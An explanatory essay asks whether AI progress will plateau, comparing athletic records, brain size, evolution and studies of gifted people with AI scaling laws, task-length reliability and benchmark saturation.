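Athletic records show the difference between better training and better equipment. The men's long jump record rose from 8.13 metres in 1935 to 8.90 in 1968 and 8.95 in 1991, and it still stood in 2025. The pole vault record rose only 3 centimetres between 1942 and 1960, from 4.77 to 4.80 metres. Then vaulters adopted flexible fibreglass poles, and by 1964 the record was 5.28 metres. The earlier plateau depended on the rigid pole as well as the athlete.

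Records can also stall when athletes are nowhere near a ceiling. Suppose the best jump of each year varies randomly around an average that never changes. The best of the first *n* years is equally likely to fall in any of them, so the chance of a new record in year *n* is 1/*n*. The expected number of records is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

which comes to about 5.2 in the first hundred years and only 0.7 in the next hundred. This would happen even if there were no limit to how far a person could jump. In practice, better training and a growing number of competitors raise the average, and records slow when those improvements do. The rules of most sports also restrict changes of design. A long jumper may not use springs, but AI developers face no such rule.

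### What would correspond to each plateau in AI

A trained AI model is in some ways like one athlete's body. Developers can also train a new model of the same kind, perhaps a larger one, or change the network's basic design, called its architecture. The table lists possible counterparts to each biological cause at these three levels.

| Cause in the body | One trained model | New model of the same kind | New architecture |
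|---|---|---|---|
| A signal restrains growth | No natural counterpart | No natural counterpart | No natural counterpart |
| Losses grow with size | No decay, but new training can overwrite old skills | More room for old and new skills together | Might keep skills separate |
| Easy parts of a skill come first | Further practice adds less | Better results, but returns diminish again | Might make harder parts easier |
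| Fuel is limited | Its computer limits its speed | Developers can add chips and electricity | Might need less energy |

Myostatin is the weakest basis for a forecast about AI. Developers often make smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on because this usually improves the final result, and they can change the schedule or start again. This looks a little like a signal restraining growth, but myostatin keeps muscle at a level that suits the rest of an animal's body, and a network doesn't have that constraint.

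Muscle protein turnover has a partial counterpart in machine learning. A stored model keeps its skills when nobody uses it, but training it on new material can damage what it learned before. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old material or building a larger network, whereas a weightlifter cannot stop protein from breaking down.

Limited fuel corresponds to limited electricity and computing power in AI. A company with a fixed number of chips also faces something like Pontzer's budget, because chips being used to answer customers' questions cannot train the next model. These limits can hold back AI development for years, but unlike a runner, who cannot add a second digestive system, a company can buy more chips.

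Learners master the easy parts of a skill first, and this is the pattern most likely to carry over to machines. A beginner at the squat quickly corrects large errors of balance, after which only small ones remain. A network can likewise learn common patterns quickly and need far more examples for rare ones. This cause does not depend on living tissue, so it passes the test for an analogy. It is also consistent with the diminishing returns in AI scaling curves. It predicts that each further improvement will be harder, but does not imply a ceiling near human ability.

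### Can redesign run out too?

People who find the biological analogy convincing can reply that every design, including a new one, has some limit. Some limits on animals come from geometry and apply equally to steel. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight increases eightfold, but the cross-section of its muscles, which largely determines their strength, increases only fourfold. The animal is then half as strong for its weight. Engineers face the same problem when they build larger cranes.

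Redesign may also bring smaller and smaller gains. After fibreglass poles brought a sudden improvement, the pole vault record kept rising and reached 6.14 metres in 1994, but by 2025 it had risen only another 16 centimetres. Breeders may eventually find that chickens cannot support any more muscle. AI researchers may similarly find the most useful architectures first and then spend decades on minor improvements.

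This argument is much better than a direct comparison with muscle because it depends on how the search for new designs works rather than on how the body works. But it doesn't show whether improvement has a limit, since shrinking gains can approach a fixed total or add up without limit, and the first few redesigns could look much the same in both cases.

Even when total gains are limited, a new kind of machine can start far ahead of its biological counterpart. Forklift designers presumably face diminishing returns too, but an ordinary warehouse forklift can lift more than a tonne, over three times what Liashchuk carried.

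## What brain size, evolution and gifted people show

Brains are a closer comparison for machine intelligence than muscles are, and natural selection has been changing their design for hundreds of millions of years. The informal argument from the body is based on this history. If intelligence was so useful to our ancestors, selection should have raised it until the benefits of a further increase no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Human intelligence would then have stopped near its present level because more of it brought too little benefit.

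Biologists often reason in a similar way. *The lemur baseline*, which compares lemurs with monkeys and apes, explains that larger brains use more energy, so researchers assume they bring cognitive benefits that make up for it.

### The best brain for an ancestral primate

Selection favours the design with the greatest benefit after subtracting its costs, which may be far below the highest possible intelligence. Suppose an ape's brain weighs *x* grams, and one more gram adds 100/*x* units of reproductive success because a smarter ape finds more food and raises more young. Fuelling that gram costs 0.1 units. Selection then favours larger brains until

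100/*x* = 0.1,

which happens at 1,000 grams. If the species learns to cook, it gets more energy from the same food, and the cost of fuelling a gram might fall to 0.05 units.

| Brain weight (grams) | Benefit of one more gram | Net gain at a cost of 0.1 | Net gain at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | −0.075 | −0.025 |

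If energy were twice as easy to get, the best brain size would double to 2,000 grams, although a brain of any given size would be just as useful as before. If energy were a thousand times easier to get, the best size would be a million grams, or one tonne. The total benefit in this example grows with the logarithm of brain weight, so it has no ceiling.

If a species' brain stops evolving to be larger at its optimum size while it still uses a lot of energy, that is some evidence against saturation. In the table, growth stops at 1,000 grams when fuel is hard to get, and an extra gram would still add 0.1 units. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. If it is at its optimum size, a slightly larger brain must still have brought a considerable benefit when growth stopped.

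The optimum has also moved during human evolution. *Australopithecus*, a relative of ours that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, about a third the size of a modern human's. The same evolutionary argument made then would have put the limit of useful intelligence far too low.

Evolution also doesn't select for many of the benefits of intelligence. Suppose one member of a band of 30 invents a better trap and everyone copies it. The inventor gets about a thirtieth of the total gain but must supply all the extra energy a larger brain uses. Selection could therefore produce much less intelligence than would be best for the band. Writing and science are only a few thousand years old, so selection has also had little time to respond to them.

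People who expect a plateau could still be right that the benefits of larger brains drop off. Brain size would stop increasing at the same point whether the benefits fell sharply beyond it or the drawbacks rose sharply. Telling these two explanations apart requires separate evidence about what larger brains can do and what drawbacks they have.

### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. The first study to measure this relationship using magnetic resonance imaging, published in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 students. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in test scores that a straight-line relationship with brain size can account for, which was about a quarter in that study.

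Later estimates were smaller. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people in total and found a correlation of 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation. On the usual IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score

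0.24 × 15 = 3.6

points higher on average. Pietschnig and colleagues also repeated the analysis with many reasonable choices of participants, tests and statistical methods. Most gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Selective reporting seemed to have inflated the results somewhat.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, published their plan before the analysis to guard against selective reporting. They studied 13,608 British adults over 40 and controlled for height, age, sex, genetic ancestry and other factors. Brain volume and test scores had a correlation of 0.19, and brain volume explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores beyond what the other factors did. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with scores 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points. Participants had only two minutes to answer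 up to 13 questions, so their scores were imprecise. Correcting for this raised the correlation to as much as 0.25, close to Pietschnig's figure.

A weak correlation between brain size and people's scores does not mean that returns are diminishing, because correlation measures how closely the scores follow a line. It can be low when many other things affect scores, even if the line is steep and never bends. Adult brains also vary too little in size to reveal much of a curve. Between 1,100 and 1,500 cubic centimetres, the logarithm of brain volume differs from a straight line by at most about 4 percent of its rise over that range. A logarithmic curve, a straight line and a curve that levels off only at much larger sizes would all fit such data about equally well.

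Nave and colleagues noticed that the relationship between brain size and test scores seemed weaker, or even absent, at the extremes of either. Diminishing returns might explain a flatter curve among the largest brains but not among the smallest, where they would make it steepest. Few people are at either extreme, so chance could also easily distort the pattern there.

These studies also don't show that a larger brain makes a person more intelligent. Good schools and health care could affect both brain size and test scores, and mental activity can itself change the brain. Size is clearly not all that matters, because men have considerably larger brains than women on average but do about equally well on tests. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of the brain's structure and connections probably compensate for the difference in size.

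### Larger brains in other animals

Other species vary much more in brain size, but comparing their intelligence is harder. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people, partly because they have larger bodies to control. Researchers have tried to allow for this with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size typical for its body. The human quotient is about seven, which means our brains are about seven times the size expected for a mammal of our size. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but less cognitive ability.

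Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) used many earlier experiments to estimate the general cognitive ability of about two dozen groups of non-human primates. Absolute brain size predicted ability best, and measures that corrected for body size did worse. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, a 2022 review, also concludes that the best predictors are absolute brain size and the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning.

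These results suggest that larger brains can bring greater ability well beyond the narrow range found in people. But they don't show how quickly ability grows, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

Absolute size may not be the right measure either. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that, of two species with equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity left for thinking. According to *Whatever you want*, a 2019 study, body size accounts for over 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates. That leaves little variation for testing theories, and the study finds that results in this field are often inconsistent.

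The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. Her team dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid containing the cells' nuclei, counts the neurons' nuclei in small samples, and uses those counts to estimate the total. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but around 98 percent are in the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which includes the neocortex, weighs about twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with our 16 billion.

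Neurons tend to be larger in rodents with larger brains. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person. In primates, neurons stay roughly the same size, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about ten times as much. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This suggests our ancestors could gain a great deal by enlarging an ordinary primate brain, although other changes, such as the evolution of language, may also have been necessary.

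Birds have even more densely packed neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that large parrots and members of the crow family had at least as many in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams, less than a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, but has slightly more neurons in the region that corresponds to the cortex. Crows and parrots can also solve some problems about as well as apes. Someone who had studied only mammals could easily have concluded that such abilities need a much larger brain.

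### Energy and the returns to learning

Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. For a human brain, that gives

86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day.

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an early human with a brain and body like ours would have had to spend more than nine hours a day finding and eating raw food. Other great apes rarely manage to feed for that long. The researchers suggest that cooking removed this obstacle, as easier access to energy did in the example of the ape. But there is little evidence that humans were cooking when their brains began to grow quickly, so better hunting or food sharing may have mattered more.

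Kaya von Eugen and colleagues (2022) found that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. The energy needed for thinking therefore varies considerably even among living brains.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) built a mathematical model of the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain. Individuals in the model use their skills to get energy, which they divide between growing and maintaining the brain, the rest of the body and the reproductive system. A larger brain can hold more skills, which bring in more energy, but the brain uses some of that energy. The researchers then calculated which pattern of growth natural selection would favour.

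The model produced brains and bodies of human size when about 60 percent of the challenges were ecological (such as finding food alone), 30 percent required cooperation, and 10 percent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant.

This result depends on how quickly the model assumes returns to learning diminish. If each new skill brings in much less energy than the one before, a large brain soon uses more energy than it helps to obtain. Human-sized brains evolve in the model when returns diminish only weakly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept returns high, since people who can learn from others rarely run out of useful things to learn.

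On this account, the value of a better brain depends partly on how much knowledge is available to it, which supports the view that other inputs matter. But the model shows only what the returns to learning might have been if its other assumptions are correct. It does not measure those returns directly, and it cannot show how they would continue for a mind far beyond the human range.

### The physical costs of size

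Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. If each of *n* neurons had a connection to every other, there would be

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

connections, so doubling the neurons would roughly quadruple the wiring. Real brains avoid most of this cost because neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski (2000) compared 59 mammal species and found that white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, grows in proportion to grey matter raised to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, therefore multiplies the white matter by about 2.3.

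Longer fibres also delay signals. In a brain twice as wide, a fibre from one side to the other is twice as long, so a signal has to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. An insulated fibre needs roughly twice the diameter for this, which gives it four times the cross-section and, with the doubled length, eight times the volume. The brain also has eight times the volume, so it has room to enlarge its existing fibres but not to add equally fast connections for all its new neurons.

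The neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated that wiring problems would make a human-like brain less efficient beyond about 3,500 cubic centimetres. If he is right, brains of the present design could grow to between two and three times their current size before these problems cancelled the benefit.

Getting rid of heat becomes harder too, because volume grows faster than surface area. If each cubic centimetre produced as much heat as before, a brain twice as wide would have to pass twice as much heat through each square centimetre of its surface. Blood removes much of the brain's heat, but the heart has to work harder to pump more blood.

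Childbirth is another constraint, because a newborn's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A human brain at birth is less than 30 percent of its adult size. Some researchers think the mother's energy supply limits a baby's growth more than her pelvis does, a view that resembles Dettmers's argument about pregnancy and digestion.

Computers face versions of all these constraints except childbirth. Developers can supply a computer with far more energy than a brain gets, and can spread its parts across several buildings to make cooling easier. Distance matters less because electronic and optical signals are much faster than nerve signals. A fast nerve fibre carries a signal across 15 centimetres in about 1.5 milliseconds, and in that time a signal in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres.

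Communication between chips is still expensive, though. Suppose a job takes one chip 1,000 seconds. Split among *n* chips, it takes 1,000/*n* seconds of calculation plus 0.1*n* seconds of communication. With 100 chips, the total is

10 + 10 = 20 seconds,

but with 200 it rises to

5 + 20 = 25 seconds.

Adding chips therefore makes the job slower, although each chip works as well as before. If engineers reduce the communication time to 0.001*n* seconds, the best number of chips rises to 1,000 and the job takes two seconds. As with the ape's brain, the best size depends on constraints that a better design can change. Large computers face diminishing returns because of wiring, but engineers cannot use the point at which a brain stops benefiting from more neurons to predict when a computer will stop benefiting from more chips.

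### Achievement among very able people

Even if brains could be much better, extra intelligence might bring little to people who already have a lot of it. The threshold hypothesis holds that beyond a certain point, greater ability stops helping or even starts to harm. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, a 2023 study of financial well-being, cites researchers who place this point at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven exceeds.

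Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether higher ability stops helping beyond some point. They used four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most relationships were either close to a straight line or practically absent. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation on average, and they found no point beyond which higher ability stopped helping.

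This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, but representative samples contain few exceptional people. Among 48,558 participants, we would expect only about five to be in the top one in 10,000. A plateau among those five would barely affect the results.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the United States in 1971 and has followed mathematically gifted people for decades. Its founders gave 12- and 13-year-olds a college entrance test because many would have got nearly everything right on an ordinary school test. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that even among adolescents in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning, differences in ability predicted educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later. Their level of ability predicted how much they achieved, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicted in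 which field.

One group in the study was about 320 people from the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44 percent had doctorates, and together they had published 392 scientific and technical papers and obtained more than $25 million in grants (Vanderbilt University, 2014). *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) describes 259 equally able people from a separate talent search at Duke University. By 40, 37 percent of them had doctorates and 9 percent held patents, so the first group's achievements were probably not a fluke.

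Ability may not be the only reason for this success. A child with an outstanding score may get special teaching and a place at a leading university, while a slightly less able child does not. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, acknowledge that ability may matter partly because it gives people access to these opportunities. They find little consistent evidence for a threshold, but they cite a correlation of only 0.16 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in the general population. Most of the research behind that figure relied on self-reported achievements.

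### The Swedish plateau in earnings

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to point the other way. It compared the wages of 59,000 men in Sweden with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

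Linköping University (2023) reports a similar pattern for occupational prestige. Among leading professions, such as accountant, doctor and judge, differences in prestige were unrelated to ability. The researchers suspect that luck and family background matter more among the most successful. However, the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out that the study covered only men in one country and only cognitive skills.

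Other Nordic countries show no such plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar military tests from Finland, with a main sample of 336,000 men. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of ability. That average rose to the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and to the 80th for the top 1 percent. Average ability therefore rose more steeply with earnings near the top.

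Terviö could not explain why Sweden's results differed. Swedish business owners might receive more of their income in forms that wage records leave out, or future high earners there might have put less effort into the test. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they report that ability rises most steeply among the highest earners in both countries. The Swedish result may be correct for Sweden, but it does not show a general limit on what ability can do.

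Even the Swedish plateau would not mean that extra ability stops raising a person's expected earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at the average ability of people at each wage, but the returns to ability depend on the average wage of people at each level of ability, which can follow a different pattern. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 people with average scores enter a well-paid profession, as do 50 out of 1,000 with high scores and 100 out of 1,000 with very high scores. Luck alone then gives one in ten members of the profession an enormous salary. These members are no more able on average than their colleagues, so average ability levels off at the top of the pay scale. Yet a person with a very high score is still ten times as likely as a person with an average score to get the enormous salary.

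### Earnings, discoveries and the human range

Earnings are also a poor measure of what intelligence contributes. A chief executive's pay may depend more on the company's size than on small differences in ability. Someone who proves an important theorem may earn an ordinary professor's salary, although people can use the theorem for centuries. Even if greater ability stopped raising pay, it could still lead to more discoveries.

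Inventions are closer to discovery, and Terviö cites Finnish research that found no plateau there either. About 7 percent of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. Inventors also depend on education, money and colleagues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intelligence. It also counts people as inventors if they apply for patents, and a patent may be worth very little.

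As Yudkowsky argued, the range of human ability is too narrow to show what would happen far beyond it. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion would have an IQ above 190, so researchers can't study a large group of people above that level. The roughly straight lines that Brown, Wai and Chabris found are weak evidence about minds outside the human range, since returns could flatten or steepen just beyond it.

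## What AI scaling laws show about diminishing returns

AI researchers can build hundreds of versions of one design, from very small to very large, and measure how well each performs, whereas brain researchers can study only the brains that evolution produced. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to these measurements, that predict a model's error from its size, training data or compute. They are the most direct evidence of how quickly returns diminish in machines, but only for the kind of error they were fitted to.

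### The Chinchilla formula

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Better predictions give a lower loss, so a model that gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 on that token, while one that gives it 10 percent has a loss of 2.3.

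Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on size and data. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. They trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

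where

- *L* is the predicted loss,
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens,
- *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor,
- *A* and α determine how much loss the model's limited size adds, and
- *B* and β determine how much its limited training adds.

The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, and concluded that developers should increase both in about equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, and over four times as much training data, and it outperformed Gopher with the same compute.

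For a model with a billion parameters, the size term is

406.4 / (10^9)^0.34 = 406.4 / 1,148 ≈ 0.35.

It falls to 0.16 at 10 billion parameters and 0.07 at 100 billion. The first 9 billion extra parameters lower the loss by about 0.19, and the next 90 billion lower it by 0.09. Per parameter, the second increase lowers the loss less than a twentieth as much as the first.

### Unpredictable text and the limit *E*

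The loss in this formula never drops below *E*, however large *N* and *D* become, so the curve levels off. But *E* is an estimate of the irreducible error, the error that remains because text is unpredictable. No reader can be sure which word follows "My neighbour named her dog", because the writer could have chosen Max or Bella. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to guessing among about five equally likely tokens, since *e*^1.69 ≈ 5.4.

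A model that reached *E* would not necessarily have reached any limit on intelligence. It would have to predict everything predictable in text, including the next step of a proof and the result that follows the description of an experiment. People may work for months before they can write such passages.

A model can also get better at hard problems with almost no change in its loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult mathematics problem. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent has a loss of 4.6 on that token, and a model that gives it 99 percent has a loss of 0.01. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the difference is less than 0.0005. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

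The value of *E* is uncertain too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

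These corrections make Chinchilla seem closer to the limit. The formula puts its loss about 0.25 above *E* with the published constants but only about 0.16 above with the new ones, so the apparent room for improvement shrinks by over a third. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly for models trained with much more compute than those used to fit it, so extrapolating it is risky.

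### Flat and steep pictures of the same progress

The table describes the improvement from a larger network in three ways. The third column gives the total loss that the published formula predicts with unlimited data.

| Parameters | Size term | Total loss | 1 / size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 6.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.76 | 13.5 |

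Total loss seems to have almost stopped falling, because the second tenfold increase in size lowers it by only 5 percent. The last column more than doubles with each tenfold increase and has no upper limit. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the size term is a straight line that slopes downward.

Which column matters depends on how people use the model. Total loss matters for compressing text because it determines how small the compressed files can be. For long calculations, avoidable mistakes matter more, and a model that makes half as many may be much more useful.

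### The price of each improvement

Another common view is that ability grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used to train the model, and also with the logarithm of the compute used to answer.

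Toby Ord considers this a very poor return. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that computer scientists usually take exponentially growing costs as a sign that a method is failing. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People noticed a clear improvement each time, but in most fields they would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources.

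Ord also examined OpenAI's scaling law from 2020, in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 doubles the accuracy, so it takes

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had managed this once, but that after another halving or two it would probably be "game over".

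The figure of a million is so high partly because total loss includes errors that nobody can avoid. The 2020 law had no term for these. In the Chinchilla formula, the size term halves when a model has 7.7 times as many parameters, and the data term halves when it has 11.9 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so halving the avoidable loss takes about

7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 90

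times as much compute. With the corrected constants it takes about 50 times. These are still severe diminishing returns, but they are much less discouraging than a factor of a million. By this measure, each 70-fold increase in compute could remove roughly half of the avoidable loss.

Ord accepts that the expense may be worthwhile. Early enthusiasts for scaling saw that companies could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had yet used, and that an AI able to do much of the world's work would be worth far more than it cost. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes diminishing returns as a rising burden. Progress can continue as long as better hardware, algorithms and systems keep that burden manageable.

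### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that a flattening curve can hide large practical gains. Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. To find the length of task that it completes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and solve:

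*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent can complete tasks ten times as long, because it makes a tenth as many errors. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look like a plateau, because it adds less than one percentage point.

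Compute still has diminishing returns. If errors per step fell only as fast as avoidable loss does in the published Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in task length would take about three million times as much compute. There could also be a limit on task length. If ambiguous instructions caused every model to make an error in one step in 1,000, no model could complete a 693-step task more than half the time without correcting its mistakes.

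Sinha and colleagues tested how task length affects accuracy by giving models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns, although each model family included at most four sizes.

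Models made more mistakes after the researchers inserted false answers into the record of earlier turns, so the errors were not independent. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start. Larger models were no less affected by errors in the record, but "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, were largely unaffected. In a version where models had to do many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning first. R1, a related thinking model, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

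Correcting mistakes makes longer tasks possible. A programmer who makes an error on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent. By the formula, the programmer can then work ten times as long before an error ruins the result.

Tasks also differ in more than length. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's model, in which failure is equally likely in each minute a human would need for the task. If this were exactly right, an AI with a 50 percent chance of success on a two-hour task would succeed on some attempts at almost every such task and fail on others. But METR found that on tasks of about this length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so random failures alone would produce the same result every time on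 fewer than one task in ten. Some tasks evidently require something the model cannot do at all, and greater accuracy on the steps it can already do won't help with those.

### Returns to compute and progress over time

Scaling laws describe what more compute achieves when the method stays the same. Graphs of AI progress usually plot it against time, so they also reflect growing investment and better algorithms. Ord uses an estimate that effective compute grows about twelvefold each year, close to the elevenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Better algorithms account for a factor of three in both estimates. At twelvefold growth, effective compute increases 90-fold every 1.8 years, so avoidable loss could halve that often even though each halving takes 90 times as much effective compute as the one before.

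The same arithmetic shows how progress could slow without any limit on intelligence. If spending stopped growing, chips stopped improving and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would triple each year and the next halving would take about four years. The plateau that Dettmers expects from hardware would be this kind of slowdown. Algorithms might improve more slowly too, since researchers need compute to test new ideas.

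Forecasts based on compute alone can also be too pessimistic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described how raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65 percent to 75 percent. By extrapolation, a $1 billion budget would raise the share to only 80 percent, and a $1 trillion budget to 90 percent. Record scores had already exceeded those figures by the time CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

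Ord objects that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed without improving the shape of the curve. If quality required exponentially growing compute before a year of progress, it still does afterward, but starting from a smaller amount. He also takes this inefficiency as a hint that much better methods may exist, because people develop general intelligence without reading the whole internet.

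### Tests with a maximum score

Any test with a maximum score must eventually level off, even if the systems taking it improve at a constant rate. A common model of test scores, also used in human intelligence testing, is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*c* − *d*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply the test distinguishes between models near that level. Suppose *k* is 1, and capability starts two units below the test's difficulty and rises by one unit a year. The yearly scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. Someone looking at the last three would see progress coming to a halt, although capability rose as much in the final year as in the first.

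ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of unfamiliar environments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. No model can score above 100 percent, but that is a limit of the test. The 30-point difference between the setups shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

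High scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and small variations in the question, those models averaged 86 percent. Most of their errors came from misperceiving images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

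A model that scores 97 percent on easy questions can therefore still improve in a way that matters. If its error rate fell from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, its score would rise by less than three points, but it would make a tenth as many mistakes. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, an AI that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. That AI would seem much less capable to someone who needs dependable work than to someone who can check each result and discard the failures.

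### Capability and task length in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the formula above in reverse, estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty from a large collection of scores. The scale can continue upwards as harder tests replace saturated ones. In November 2026, the highest score on the index was above its earlier trend.

As with other measures of ability, the distances between scores on the index depend on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a different formula might fit the data equally well but space the scores differently. The index also appeared to start rising faster in 2024, which Lewis suspects was partly due to new reasoning tests that distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do.

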